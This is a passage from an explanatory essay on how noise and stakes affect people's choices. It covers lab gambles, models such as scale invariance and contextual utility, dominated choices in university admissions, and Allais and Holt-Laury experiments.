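It's also odd that people are this cautious about winning less than a dollar. The usual explanation for risk aversion is that each extra dollar matters less as a person gets richer, but 90 cents barely changes anyone's wealth. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if diminishing value explained people's caution about tiny bets, the same people would also turn down extremely favourable larger ones. A different explanation is that people perceive the amounts imprecisely.

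### Blurred amounts of money

When people estimate the number of dots on a screen without counting, their errors grow roughly in proportion to the number. They may be off by 2 when there are 20 dots and by 20 when there are 200. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) suggests that people judge money intuitively in much the same way, even when they have read the exact figures.

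In their model, each amount registers in the mind as its logarithm plus some random noise. Consider someone choosing between a sure amount $C$ and a gamble that pays $X$ with a known probability. The chance that they take the gamble is

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(X/C) - t}{\sqrt{2}\,\nu}\right)$$

where ν is the amount of noise and $t$ is the threshold that $\ln(X/C)$ must reach for the person to take the gamble half the time. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. Only the ratio of $X$ to $C$ appears in the formula, so multiplying both amounts by ten has no effect on the choice.

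The model explains both the randomness in people's choices and their caution about small bets. A sensible person who knows that their impressions are noisy will adjust them towards the amounts they usually see, because an amount that seems unusually large is probably smaller than it seems. This adjustment makes people undervalue the prize in a gamble relative to the smaller sure amount, so the noise makes them look risk averse however small the bet.

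Khaw and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 students at Columbia University. Each made several hundred choices between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of a prize one to four times as large. Someone who only wanted to maximise average winnings would take the gamble whenever the prize was more than 1.72 times the sure amount. The students saw the same problems repeatedly, in random order, which showed how consistently they answered.

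The students' choices followed almost the same curve at each level of payoff when plotted against the ratio of the prize to the sure amount. The curve was slightly flatter at the highest level, $31.40, so if anything the students responded less to differences between the options when more money was at stake. But fewer students faced choices at that level, and Khaw and colleagues suggest that people may not have expected prizes above $50.

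They compared this scale-invariant model with one that fitted a separate curve to each payoff level. After allowing for the extra flexibility of the separate curves, the evidence favoured scale invariance for 19 of the 20 students. Because this result holds for individuals and not just their average, it counts against the argument that each person has a fixed β. The scale-invariant model also did much better than a logit model with risk-averse utility, even when risk aversion and noise could vary between students. If one of these two models is correct, the data favour scale invariance by more than $10^{26}$ to 1.

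That ratio applies only to the models Khaw and colleagues compared and the range of payoffs they used, in which the highest sure amount was less than six times the lowest. Holt and Laury tried a much wider range in 2002, multiplying payoffs by up to 90. Choices in hypothetical gambles hardly changed, but with real money people became more cautious as the payoffs grew, which doesn't necessarily mean they made fewer mistakes. Khaw and colleagues aren't sure whether people became more cautious because the amounts ran into hundreds of dollars or because the gambles were of a different kind.

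*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) also reports that scale affects which gambles people choose. Larger payoffs changed the pattern of choices in 74% of the problems for participants who saw the probability of each possible payoff, and in 66% for those who didn't. Only the group that didn't see the probabilities became more sensitive to differences in risk between the options as payoffs rose, so no single adjustment to β would capture both groups' responses.

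Khaw and colleagues don't think people perceive every amount so vaguely. They expect anyone who can count to choose a sure $22 over a sure $20 every time. They also avoided round numbers and simple probabilities so that students would rely on intuition instead of arithmetic. If higher stakes lead people to use a calculator, they could make far fewer mistakes even if their intuitive judgements stay just as noisy.

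### Comparing the gap with the range

People may also judge a gap against the range of payoffs in front of them. A difference of $10 seems large when the possible prizes run from $0 to $20, and small when they run from $0 to $10,000. Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, builds this idea into a model called contextual utility. The chance of choosing the first of two options depends on

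$$\lambda\,\frac{V_1 - V_2}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the values of the options, and $u_{\max}$ and $u_{\min}$ are the values of the best and worst prizes that either option could yield.

Suppose someone who doesn't mind risk chooses between a sure $50 and a coin flip for $120 or nothing. The coin flip is worth $60 on average, so the gap between the options is $10, and the range from the lowest payoff to the highest is $120. If every amount is ten times larger, the gap is $100 and the range is $1,200. The gap is a twelfth of the range in both cases, so the model predicts the same error rate. This also holds for people who dislike risk, if the value of money follows a power function like the one Goeree and colleagues use.

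Wilcox developed contextual utility to solve a problem with the usual way of measuring risk aversion. A more risk-averse person should choose the safe option more often. But in an ordinary logit model, raising the estimate of someone's risk aversion also changes the size of every gap in value, so the model can predict more random choices instead of more cautious ones. Dividing by the range avoids this. In one set of lottery choices, contextual utility explained the data at least as well as the other models Wilcox tried, and it was particularly good at predicting new choices.

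Khaw and colleagues cite an experiment by Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin that gives some independent support to the idea that the range matters. People's choices between lotteries became less random when the payoffs across the experiment covered a narrower range. That range spanned many decisions, whereas Wilcox uses the range within a single decision.

### Choices between more valuable things

Ratio perception and contextual utility make the same prediction when every payoff is multiplied, but different predictions when the same amount is added to each. A difference of $1 is a much smaller proportion of $12 than of $2. If people perceive ratios, they should find it harder to choose between $11 and $12 than between $1 and $2, at least when they judge by intuition. Contextual utility predicts no change for someone who doesn't mind risk, because the gap and the range stay the same. The Boltzmann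 model also predicts no change.

In *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity* (2022), Blair Shevlin, Stephanie Smith and colleagues report that people chose faster and more accurately between two valuable options than between two options of little value, the opposite of what ratio perception predicts. According to Ohio State's *People are fast and accurate when making high-value decisions* (2022), people slowed down and considered the options more carefully when the researchers told them a high-value decision was coming.

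The psychologists Angelo Pirrone and Konstantinos Tsetsos objected that the experiments presented many high-value choices together, which might have made people more motivated without making them better at telling valuable things apart. Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos*, pointed out that the difference in value between the options was matched across high-value and low-value choices, so people gained as much from choosing well in both. They also ran another experiment that mixed high-value and low-value choices together, and its 52 participants were again faster and more accurate when the values were high.

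The improvement does not seem to be general. Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025), in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, reanalysed 40 datasets, accounting for the difference in value between the options. People usually chose faster when both options were more valuable, but on average they were neither more nor less accurate. Results varied even among the five datasets from Shevlin's team. Accuracy rose significantly with value in three, but fell significantly in one where 75 people made choices involving numbers.

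The exception was judging brightness. People were worse at saying which of two lights was brighter when both were bright, as ratio perception predicts. A typical increase in overall brightness (one standard deviation) cut the odds of a correct answer by more than a fifth. In choices between things people liked, such as snacks, the same increase in overall value raised the odds of a correct choice by about 3%, with a confidence interval from a 2% decrease to a 9% increase.

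So a model taken from experiments on lights may not apply to choices between snacks. But these results are weaker evidence about money. Researchers usually measure how much people value a snack by asking them to rate it, and the rating may already reflect diminishing sensitivity. For example, someone might rate snacks worth $1, $2 and $4 to them as 3, 4 and 5, which turns equal ratios into equal gaps. An experiment that compares gaps between those ratings could not detect that the person thinks in ratios.

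These experiments made both options more valuable but kept the gap between them the same, so the loss from a mistake was no larger than before. None of them tested the effect of multiplying payoffs.

### Which formulas fit the evidence

| Choice rule | If every payoff is multiplied | If the same amount is added to every payoff | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann model with a fixed β per dollar | Far fewer mistakes | No change | McKelvey and colleagues; Khaw and colleagues |
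| Random choice a fixed share of the time | No change | No change | Seekers' preference for heads in McKelvey and colleagues |
| Ratio perception | No change | More mistakes | Most non-visual choices in Pirrone and colleagues |
| Contextual utility, for someone who doesn't mind risk | No change | No change | Fewer mistakes for larger prizes in the online games experiment |
| Boltzmann model in which β falls more slowly than payoffs rise | Somewhat fewer mistakes | No change | The rate of decline differs between experiments |

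*Predictions of five choice rules when the payoffs change.*

A Boltzmann model with a fixed β per dollar is the hardest of these to defend. It greatly overstates how much people improve when payoffs rise, and the results from individual students make it hard to attribute this error to differences between people.

Exact scale invariance is a better approximation for the roughly fourfold to sixfold payoff increases in the experiments by McKelvey and Khaw than for the fortyfold increase in the online games experiment, where it fails. A model that divides the payoff gap by the range of payoffs but lets sensitivity rise slowly with scale could fit all three results. It would also need to include some random choice to account for careless participants.

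Nobody has established how slowly sensitivity rises as payoffs grow, and error rates depend heavily on it. Suppose someone makes a mistake 27% of the time, and every payoff then becomes a hundred times larger. Their error rate drops to about 2% if β falls with an exponent of 0.7, but only to 17% if the exponent is 0.9.

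## Are costly mistakes rarer in real markets?

The experiments that multiplied payoffs mostly offered people a few dollars or tens of dollars, whereas free university tuition is worth thousands. Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know what people want, so they can't easily tell a mistake from an unusual taste. Mistakes are easier to identify in countries where university applicants can list the same course twice, once with free or subsidised tuition and once at full price. Almost everyone would rather pay less for the same course, so an applicant who lists only the full-price version has probably made a mistake.

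### Why asking for the cheaper place is safe

Many countries match students to courses with a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each applicant submits a ranked list, and a computer first considers everyone for their first choice. Each course provisionally keeps its highest-scoring applicants, up to the number of places, and rejects the rest. The computer then considers the rejected applicants for their next choice, where they can displace lower-scoring applicants. This continues until every applicant either has a place or has no choices left.

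Listing an ambitious first choice doesn't hurt an applicant's chances at their second, because an applicant who misses the first competes for the second on equal terms. Each course's cutoff is the lowest score it admitted, and each applicant gets the highest-ranked course on their list whose cutoff they meet.

Suppose Anna scores 80, and the cutoff for economics is 85 with free tuition and 70 at full price. She gets the full-price place whether she lists the free version first or leaves it out. But if the cutoff for the free version turns out to be 78 and she has left it out, she loses the free tuition. Economists call leaving it out a dominated choice because it can never help her and sometimes hurts. The mistake is costly if listing the free version would have got her the free place, and harmless otherwise.

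### How many applicants give up money

About 100,000 people a year apply for bachelor's degrees in Hungary. *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) found that 11% of applicants gave up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these mistakes were costly, and the applicants who made them lost $6,600 on average. Averaged over everyone who made the mistake, the loss was roughly $800 to $1,200, when the Hungarian minimum wage was about $4,000 a year.

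An earlier draft, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2018), shows how easy the mistake was to avoid. The two versions of a course appeared next to each other on the application form, and adding the second was free. Some applicants may have thought they would be charged for each entry, but 7.9% of those whose own bill must have shown them that they weren't still made the mistake.

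Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic ‘Mistakes’*, studied applicants in the Australian state of Victoria, where a subsidised place saved a student about 10,000 Australian dollars a year. Applicants could list up to 12 courses. The researchers excluded anyone who listed all 12, because they might have had to drop a course they wanted. Of the 2,915 who listed a full-price course that also had a subsidised version, 1,009 left out the subsidised version at least once.

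*“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, examines applications to graduate psychology programmes in Israel that offered some places with scholarships. For master's students, the scholarships were worth from about $2,000 to over $23,000 a year. Applicants could rank the versions of a programme with and without a scholarship separately. They were told in letters, in emails and on the website that an honest list was best, and they saw a warning if they listed only one version of a programme. Even so, 130 of 672 applicants either left out the scholarship version or ranked it below the version without one.

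| Country | Lists on which the mistake could show | Lists with the mistake | Share of mistakes that were costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 2009–2014 | about 214,000 | 27% | 12–19% |
| Australia, 2007 | 2,915 | 35% | 1–20% |
| Israel, 2014–2015 | 672 | 19% | 2–8% |

*Applicants who passed up a cheaper version of a course they had listed. The mistake can show only on lists that include the more expensive version.*

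The last column gives ranges because nobody knows where applicants would have ranked the cheaper place. Leaving it out is more likely to have left Anna worse off if she would have put it at the top of her list than if she would have put it near the bottom.

Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed US medical students after they had ranked hospitals for their training. According to Hassidim and colleagues, 17% of the 579 who responded said that their list did not show their true preferences, but only 5% gave strategic reasons. The rest mentioned other considerations, such as family, or said they had made an error. Such answers probably understate the problem, because when Hassidim and colleagues surveyed Israeli applicants, only 29 of 53 who had passed up a scholarship in this way admitted it.

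In *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents*, Artemov, Che and He (2022) compare the three countries in the table and conclude that mistakes are common but seldom change where an applicant ends up. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a review of the field, reaches the same conclusion. But this doesn't prove that people avoid costly mistakes. If most applicants had no chance of a scholarship, even random mistakes would mostly be harmless.

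In the Israeli data, 60 of the 567 applicants who did not make the mistake won a funded place, or about 11%. If mistakes had been random, about the same share of them should have been costly. Only 2–8% were, so mistakes seem to have been more common among people with less to lose, though this rough comparison rests on at most ten applicants.

### Comparing people with different stakes

The expected cost of leaving out a cheaper place is the chance of getting it times its value. If a waiver is worth $6,000, leaving it out costs an applicant with a 1% chance of getting it $60 on average, and one with a 50% chance $3,000. In the Boltzmann model, this cost is the difference in expected value between listing the place and leaving it out, so applicants with better chances should make fewer mistakes.

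In all three countries, applicants with more to lose made fewer mistakes. In Hungary, applicants with better grades made fewer, and in Israel, applicants whom no programme wanted were about twice as likely as other applicants to make one. But strong applicants may also understand the system better, in which case they would make fewer mistakes even if nothing were at stake.

Most comparisons between large and small decisions also compare different decision-makers, who may not have the same expert help. A household with a £500,000 mortgage saves more by switching to a cheaper loan than one with a £50,000 mortgage, but it is also more likely to have an adviser. Suppose households with advisers miss a good chance to switch 5% of the time and those without miss it 20% of the time, however large the loan. If most large borrowers have advisers, mistakes will look rarer when the stakes are high,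 even though doubling everyone's loan would not reduce them. Comparisons between large and small companies have the same problem, because a large company can hire specialists who make the same kind of decision every week.

The Australian data partly separate the effect of ability from that of the chance of admission. Applicants took a general test that played no part in admissions, as well as the exams that determined their admission score. Among people with the same general test result who had listed a full-price course, those with an admission score ten points higher were about 5.5 percentage points less likely to leave out a subsidised version. People with better general test results also made fewer mistakes, so both ability and the chance of admission seem to matter. But people with the same test result can differ in other ways, such as how much advice they got.

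### When the government changed the odds

Better evidence comes from a change that Hungarian applicants did not choose. In December 2011, the government, trying to reduce its debt, cut the number of funded places by 81% in business and economics, law, and social sciences, and by 7% in other fields. Some courses lost all their funded places in 2012, so Shorrer and Sóvágó compared 2011 with 2013, when every course had some again, though far fewer than before.

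The mistake rate among applications from school-leavers in the three affected fields rose from 5.5% in 2011 to 24.7% in 2013, and was still 21% a year later. In the other fields it hardly changed. Applicants became much more likely to leave out the funded version when they had less chance of getting it, as the Boltzmann model predicts. The researchers later published this part of their work as *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism*.

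Changes in who applied may explain some of the rise. People who could not afford tuition, and so never listed a full-price place, may have switched to other fields. This would have raised the mistake rate among those who remained, even if none of them had changed how they applied. Shorrer and Sóvágó calculate that in the worst case this accounts for half of the rise. Among people who applied to both affected and unaffected fields, the cut raised the mistake rate by about 10 percentage points in 2013 and 12 in 2014.

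The government also began to require students with waivers to work in Hungary after graduating or repay the money, which might have put some people off waivers. But this rule applied in every field. Mistakes rose sharply in law, which trains people to work in Hungary, but not in medicine, whose graduates are especially likely to emigrate.

The Boltzmann model predicts the rise in mistakes surprisingly well here. The three fields had about 8,300 funded places in 2011 and about 2,070 in 2013, and applications from school-leavers fell from 40,684 to 26,341, so funded places per application fell by about 60%. If every applicant's chance of a waiver fell by that much and β stayed the same, the model predicts a rise in mistakes from 5.5% to 25%, almost exactly what happened. The match is partly luck, since up to half of the rise may be due to changes in who applied, and applicants' chances varied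 widely. Still, the prediction is far closer than in the experiments that multiplied payoffs, perhaps because people can see that a place is out of reach more easily than they can respond to a different amount of money.

### The same person with different odds

Shorrer and Sóvágó also used applications from before the funding cut to compare courses on the same person's list, which rules out differences between people in ability, advice and experience. An applicant might list one course where waivers were easy to get and another where they were hard. When the cutoff for a funded place was 10 percentiles higher, the same applicant was about 0.4 percentage points more likely to make the mistake. Going from the 10th percentile to the 90th would add about 3 points, which is large compared with the average mistake rate of 2.2% on these applications.

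A simple comparison between courses would probably understate how much more often the same student makes mistakes when applying to selective courses, because strong students make fewer mistakes and tend to apply to the most selective courses.

In a laboratory experiment by Shengwu Li, groups of four people ranked four cash prizes of up to $1.25, after each person had received a random score from 1 to 10. The person with the highest score got the top prize on their list, the next person got their favourite of those left, and so on. The best strategy was to list the prizes from largest to smallest, but 29% of lists were in a different order. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the same person was about three times as likely to make this mistake with the lowest score as with the highest. Someone with the lowest score usually gets whatever is left, so the order of their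 list hardly affects what they win.

These three comparisons are good evidence that people make fewer mistakes when a mistake is more likely to hurt them. None of them changed the value of the prize while keeping the odds the same. In Hungary, the closest evidence is that richer applicants, to whom a waiver presumably matters less, made more mistakes than poorer applicants with similar grades. The funding cut also increased mistakes about half as much among applicants the government classed as disadvantaged. But rich and poor applicants differ in many other ways, so this evidence is weaker.

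### Mistaken beliefs about the odds

In Hungary, at least one in eight of these mistakes was costly. Hardly any would be if people left out a waiver only when they had almost no chance of getting it. The losses were also large by laboratory standards. If applicants had the same β per dollar as the seekers in McKelvey and colleagues' matching-pennies games, hardly anyone would make a mistake that cost even $10 on average.

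Shorrer and Sóvágó think many applicants were too pessimistic. Suppose an applicant has a 12% chance of a $6,600 waiver but believes the chance is 0.1%. Leaving the waiver out of her application costs her $792 on average, but she thinks it costs $6.60. If the payoff gap in the Boltzmann model is based on people's beliefs, the model predicts only that they avoid mistakes they expect to be costly.

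Hungarian school-leavers had good reason to be unsure of their chances, because they submitted their lists in February, before their final exams. Afterwards they could reorder the list or remove courses but not add any, so someone who had left out the funded version of a course could not add it after doing better than expected.

Applicants in Victoria could revise their lists freely once they knew their scores. After the results came out, more applicants left out a subsidised version, but this was costly for fewer of them. Unexpectedly good results reduced costly mistakes most. If applicants had not changed their lists, good results would have made costly mistakes more common, because more applicants would have qualified for the subsidised places they had left out. People seem to have corrected their lists when they learned that a mistake would probably be costly.

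An experiment in Mexico City points to the same conclusion. The economists Matteo Bobba and Veronica Frisancho gave students a practice version of the high-school entrance exam and told some of them their results. Those who learned they had underestimated themselves then put more academic schools on their lists. Bobba and Frisancho think these students had learned which schools would suit them. Hassidim and colleagues suggest that the students may instead have wanted those schools all along but left them out because they expected to be rejected.

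Pessimism can't explain mistakes that are certain to cost money. Suppose one health plan costs $600 a year more than another, and in return the patient pays up to $400 less before the insurance starts to cover treatment. Anyone who picks the more expensive plan loses at least $200, whether they stay healthy or fall ill. Shorrer and Sóvágó note that researchers have found dominated choices in health insurance and retirement saving, with costs comparable to those in Hungary. Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor reported such choices of health plan in 2017. Someone who makes this kind of mistake must have compared the options badly or not at all, as with the students in Nairobi who gave wrong answers with a month's income at stake.

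### People who misunderstand the system

Some applicants thought that misreporting their preferences would help them. In a 2014 survey of Israeli applicants, 18% said it helped to rank a programme higher if they were more likely to get into it, although the organisers had told everyone that it didn't. Higher stakes could make mistakes more likely for these people, because someone who believes that asking for a scholarship reduces the chance of admission has more reason to avoid asking when admission matters more.

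People also made different kinds of mistakes in the two countries. In Hungary, nearly everyone who made a mistake left out the cheaper version, which makes sense if they thought they wouldn't get in. In Israel, about half ranked it below the more expensive version, which is harder to explain that way. Shorrer and Sóvágó suspect the difference arises because Hungary publishes a cutoff score for every course, which makes it easier for applicants to see how places are decided. Israeli applicants who asked were given a description of the matching procedure instead.

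When people in Li's experiment submitted lists ranking the prizes, 36% of games ended with at least one person getting a different prize from the one they would have got if everyone had ranked the prizes correctly. When people instead took turns picking from the prizes that were left, this fell to 7%. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022), which reports these figures, offers an explanation other than misunderstanding. People who hate disappointment may avoid asking for something they probably won't get. If so, a dishonest list may reflect their tastes rather than a mistake.

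That explanation is less convincing when the same person treats similar choices differently. In Israel, 289 applicants listed more than one programme both with and without a scholarship, and 24 of them ranked the scholarship version higher for one programme but not for another. A general dislike of scholarships can't explain this, though an applicant might fear rejection more at one programme than at another. In Hungary, applicants could turn down a waiver after winning it and still keep their place, so they lost nothing by asking for one.

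People may understand a decision better when they have more personal experience of it. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) compares 108 parents with 108 students in an experiment using deferred acceptance. Thirteen per cent of parents and 19% of students earned less because they submitted a dishonest list. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage for parents.

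### What an observer can infer from a list

These mistakes matter to anyone who uses people's lists to work out what they want. Suppose a student would love to study medicine but leaves it off her list because she has no chance of getting in. An observer who assumes the list is honest and complete will conclude that she prefers every course on it to medicine.

Artemov and colleagues show that this error can affect almost everyone, even if no one makes a mistake that harms them much. Their theory assumes only that the most anyone can lose by a mistake shrinks towards zero as the number of applicants and places grows. Cutoffs are more predictable in a larger market, so people can tell which courses are out of reach and can list those in any order, or leave them out, at almost no risk. Nearly everyone could then submit a dishonest list, and nearly everyone would still get the same place as if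 all applicants had been honest.

They solve this by comparing only the courses that an applicant could have got into. If Anna met the cutoffs for economics and history and ended up in economics, she probably prefers economics to history. We can't reliably infer her view of medicine from her list, because she could not have got into it.

Artemov and colleagues tested this approach on simulated applicants who often left out courses beyond their reach. They estimated what the applicants wanted and used the estimates to predict where each would end up after a change in the admission rules. They got 25% of placements wrong when they assumed the lists were honest, and up to 40% wrong when they assumed no applicant would change their list under the new rules. When they used only the courses within each applicant's reach, they got 4.5% wrong.

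## Fitting random-utility models to real decisions

Hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same university course, so researchers can spot a mistake in an application without knowing much about the applicant. Most decisions are harder to judge. Someone who turns down a good gamble may dislike risk or may have misjudged its value. Researchers fit random-utility models to separate tastes from mistakes, estimating both from the same choices.

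### How researchers estimate a model

The researcher starts with a formula for value that contains an unknown number. A common one for a sum of money $x$ is

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

where $r$ again measures risk aversion. Someone with an $r$ of 0 cares only about average winnings. (When $r$ is exactly 1, the logarithm of $x$ replaces the formula.) Under expected utility theory, a gamble is worth the average of $u$ over its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The researcher then adds a rule for errors, such as the Boltzmann model with an unknown β.

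Any guess at $r$ and β gives a probability for every choice that people made. The researcher looks for the guess that makes the actual choices most likely, by maximising

$$\ln L(r,\beta) = \sum_i \ln P_i(r,\beta)$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose in decision $i$. Suppose someone makes three choices. One guess gave them probabilities of 80%, 70% and 60%, which multiply to 34%. Another gave them 90%, 90% and 20%, which multiply to 16%. The first guess fits better, because the other was badly wrong about the last choice.

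When behaviour changes with the stakes, either the errors or the tastes may have changed. Suppose someone can have £5 for certain or flip a coin for £12 or nothing, and they choose the coin flip 73% of the time. The Boltzmann model predicts this for someone who doesn't mind risk and has a β of 1 per pound. When the amounts are raised to £50 and £120, they choose the coin flip only half the time. Their β may have dropped to zero, so that they choose at random. Or they may be as precise as before but more cautious, so that £50 for certain is worth as much to them as the coin flip.

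A researcher can tell these apart by varying the sure amount from, say, £20 to £80. Someone who chooses at random takes the coin flip half the time, whatever the sure amount. A precise but cautious person nearly always chooses the coin flip over £20 and almost never over £80. The amount at which people switch shows their taste for risk, and how sharply they switch shows how much they err.

Even then, the estimates depend on the formulas. With the value formula above, multiplying every payoff by $s$ multiplies every gap in value by $s^{1-r}$. So $r$ determines both how cautious the person is and how quickly errors fall as payoffs rise. If $r$ is 0.5, payoffs a hundred times larger widen the gaps tenfold. If $r$ is above 1, larger payoffs narrow the gaps, and the model predicts more random choices. A researcher who assumes the wrong rule for errors will therefore tend to misestimate people's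 tastes too.

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on such assumptions. It re-examines the inconsistency that Grether and Plott studied, in which people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Someone with stable preferences can produce this pattern if they make more errors in one task than in the other, although many researchers have concluded from it that people have no stable preferences.

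O'Donoghue and colleagues tested whether the results of 323 earlier experiments were consistent with stable preferences. Even under their strictest assumptions about errors, only 20% of the experiments showed a statistically significant inconsistency. They then analysed other experiments in which the same people had both made choices and stated prices. Assuming that tastes and errors follow normal distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of results. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups and more cautious when pricing in the rest. Thaler's favourite example of a mistake that people still make when real money is at stake may therefore be partly due to noise, though probably not entirely.

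### The Allais choice with a month's income at stake

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that many people answer in a way expected utility theory rules out. Each choice is between a safe option and a risky one, and the payoff depends on which of 100 balls is drawn. In the first choice, called the certainty set here, the safe option pays a prize of $X$ whichever ball is drawn. The risky option pays $X$ for 89 of the balls, $5X$ for 10, and nothing for one. The second choice, the long-odds set, is the same except that those 89 balls pay nothing under either option, so the safe option gives an 11% chance of $X$ and the risky option a 10% chance of $5X$.

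The 89 balls pay the same whichever option a person takes, so according to the theory they shouldn't affect the choice. The other 11 balls offer the same choice in both sets, so someone who prefers the safe option in one set should prefer it in the other. But Allais expected people to take the certain prize in the certainty set and the risky option in the long-odds set, especially when the prizes were large compared with their wealth.

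*How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 955 students in Nairobi. $X$ was either 100 Kenyan shillings (about 80 cents) or 10,000 shillings (the median student's monthly income). The top prize in the large version was worth about five months' income. Students playing for real money made a single choice, in one of the two sets. Others answered both questions hypothetically.

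| Payoffs | Chose the safe option, certainty set | Chose the safe option, long-odds set | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, small | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 |
| Real, large | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Hypothetical, small | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 |
| Hypothetical, large | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 |

*Choices in the experiment by Gneezy and colleagues. Differences are based on unrounded figures.*

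If every student followed expected utility, the differences in the last column would be zero apart from noise. With real money, the difference rose from 9.8 to 24.1 points when the payoffs became a hundred times larger. The larger payoffs did not bring students closer to the theory, even though they took longer to decide, 184 seconds on average instead of 155.

The safe option also became far more popular in both sets. In either set, it pays on average 39% of $X$ less than the risky one, which is about 31 cents with the small payoffs and $31 with the large ones. The students most likely became cautious because a month's income was at stake, but an observer who assumed that they cared only about average winnings would conclude that they made a $31 mistake much more often than a 31-cent one.

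The Boltzmann model combined with expected utility can't explain the difference between the sets, whatever the value of β. If winning nothing has a value of zero, the safe option is worth $0.11\,u(X) - 0.10\,u(5X)$ more than the risky one in both sets, so the model predicts the same share of safe choices in each. Among students who answered both questions for large hypothetical payoffs, 38.4% showed the pattern that Allais predicted and 7.5% showed the reverse, whereas random errors of the same size in both sets would make the two patterns equally common.

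### Could noise explain the rise?

Gneezy and colleagues argue that noise can't explain why the difference grew. In a random-utility model, errors push choices towards 50%, the rate at which someone choosing entirely at random would take the safe option. With small payoffs, students took the safe option 14.8% and 5.1% of the time, so the shares who truly preferred it should be even lower. Noise could account for the whole difference of 9.8 points even if no student preferred the safe option.

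With large payoffs, the shares were 56.0% and 31.8%, on opposite sides of 50%. Errors would have pulled both towards 50%, so the true difference should be larger than the 24.1 points the researchers observed. If higher stakes reduced noise, as the Boltzmann model predicts, this effect would have been weaker, but any remaining noise would still have made the difference look smaller.

This argument works for people with the same tastes, but it can fail for a group whose tastes differ. O'Donoghue and colleagues make this point about choosing and pricing, and it also applies to the two Allais sets. Suppose 32% of students strongly prefer the safe option and always choose it in both sets. The other 68% slightly prefer the risky option. They always choose it in the long-odds set, but they find the certainty set harder and mistakenly choose the safe option there 35% of the time. The safe option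 then gets 56% of choices in the certainty set and 32% in the long-odds set, almost exactly as in the experiment, even though every student's preferences obey expected utility.

The example requires students to have found the certainty set much harder, which nobody has shown, and to have made many errors in a simple choice with a month's income at stake. Still, it shows that the argument about noise depends on an assumption about how alike the students were.

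The difference between the two sets could also have been wider with large payoffs simply because students became more cautious overall. The odds of choosing the safe option were 3.2 times higher in the certainty set than in the long-odds set with small payoffs, and 2.7 times higher with large payoffs. In a Boltzmann model, this means the attraction of certainty relative to noise was about the same in both versions. The same attraction changes more people's choices when they are nearly undecided than when almost everyone prefers the risky option.

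Either way, the experiment contradicts the claim that people follow expected utility once enough money is at stake. It doesn't show that they made more mistakes, because neither option is the right answer. Allais thought it reasonable to care about certainty when a fortune is at stake, and taking a sure month's income may not be a mistake for someone who would bitterly regret losing it.

### Caution grows with real stakes

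Other experiments suggest that people's taste for risk changes with the stakes. Gneezy and colleagues cite studies by Hans Binswanger of farmers in India (1980) and by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in China (1992), in which people became more cautious as the amounts grew.

In the best-known experiment, by Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002), participants made ten choices between a safer lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that paid $3.85 or 10 cents. The chance of the higher prize in both lotteries rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about average winnings would take the safer lottery four times and then switch. Participants took it 5.2 times on average. When Holt and Laury made the real payoffs 20 times larger, the average rose to 6.0, and at 90 times it was 7.2. Scaling up hypothetical payoffs by the same amounts had little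 effect.

Lower noise could explain part of this increase. Someone who picked at random would choose the safer lottery five times on average, so noise at small stakes could have hidden people's real caution. For noise to explain all of the increase, participants would have to have wanted the safer lottery 7.2 times at small stakes too, and about nine in ten of their choices there would have had to be random to bring the average down to 5.2. But most participants switched from the safer lottery to the riskier one just once, as the odds improved, a pattern that random choice would produce only about 1% of the time. Most of the increase therefore probably reflects a change in caution.

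In Holt and Laury's statistical model, the change also comes from people's tastes. They used a ratio rule with a constant amount of noise, so multiplying the value of both lotteries by the same factor does not change choices. Their formula for value was flexible enough to let people become more cautious as the amounts grow. The model fitted well, but it did not allow for people paying more attention at higher stakes.

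### When cautious people seem to take more risks

The standard models don't always predict that a more cautious person will take a gamble less often, as they should. Wilcox designed contextual utility to avoid this flaw. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, illustrate it with a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with a 10% chance and $1 otherwise. In a Boltzmann model with expected utility, greater caution stops lowering the predicted chance of taking the gamble beyond some level of risk aversion.

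| Risk aversion ($r$) | Sure amount worth as much as the gamble | Predicted chance of taking the gamble (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 87% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 22% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 33% |
| 5 | $1.03 | 44% |

*Predictions of the Boltzmann model for a gamble against a sure $5, calculated from the formula that Apesteguia and Ballester use.*

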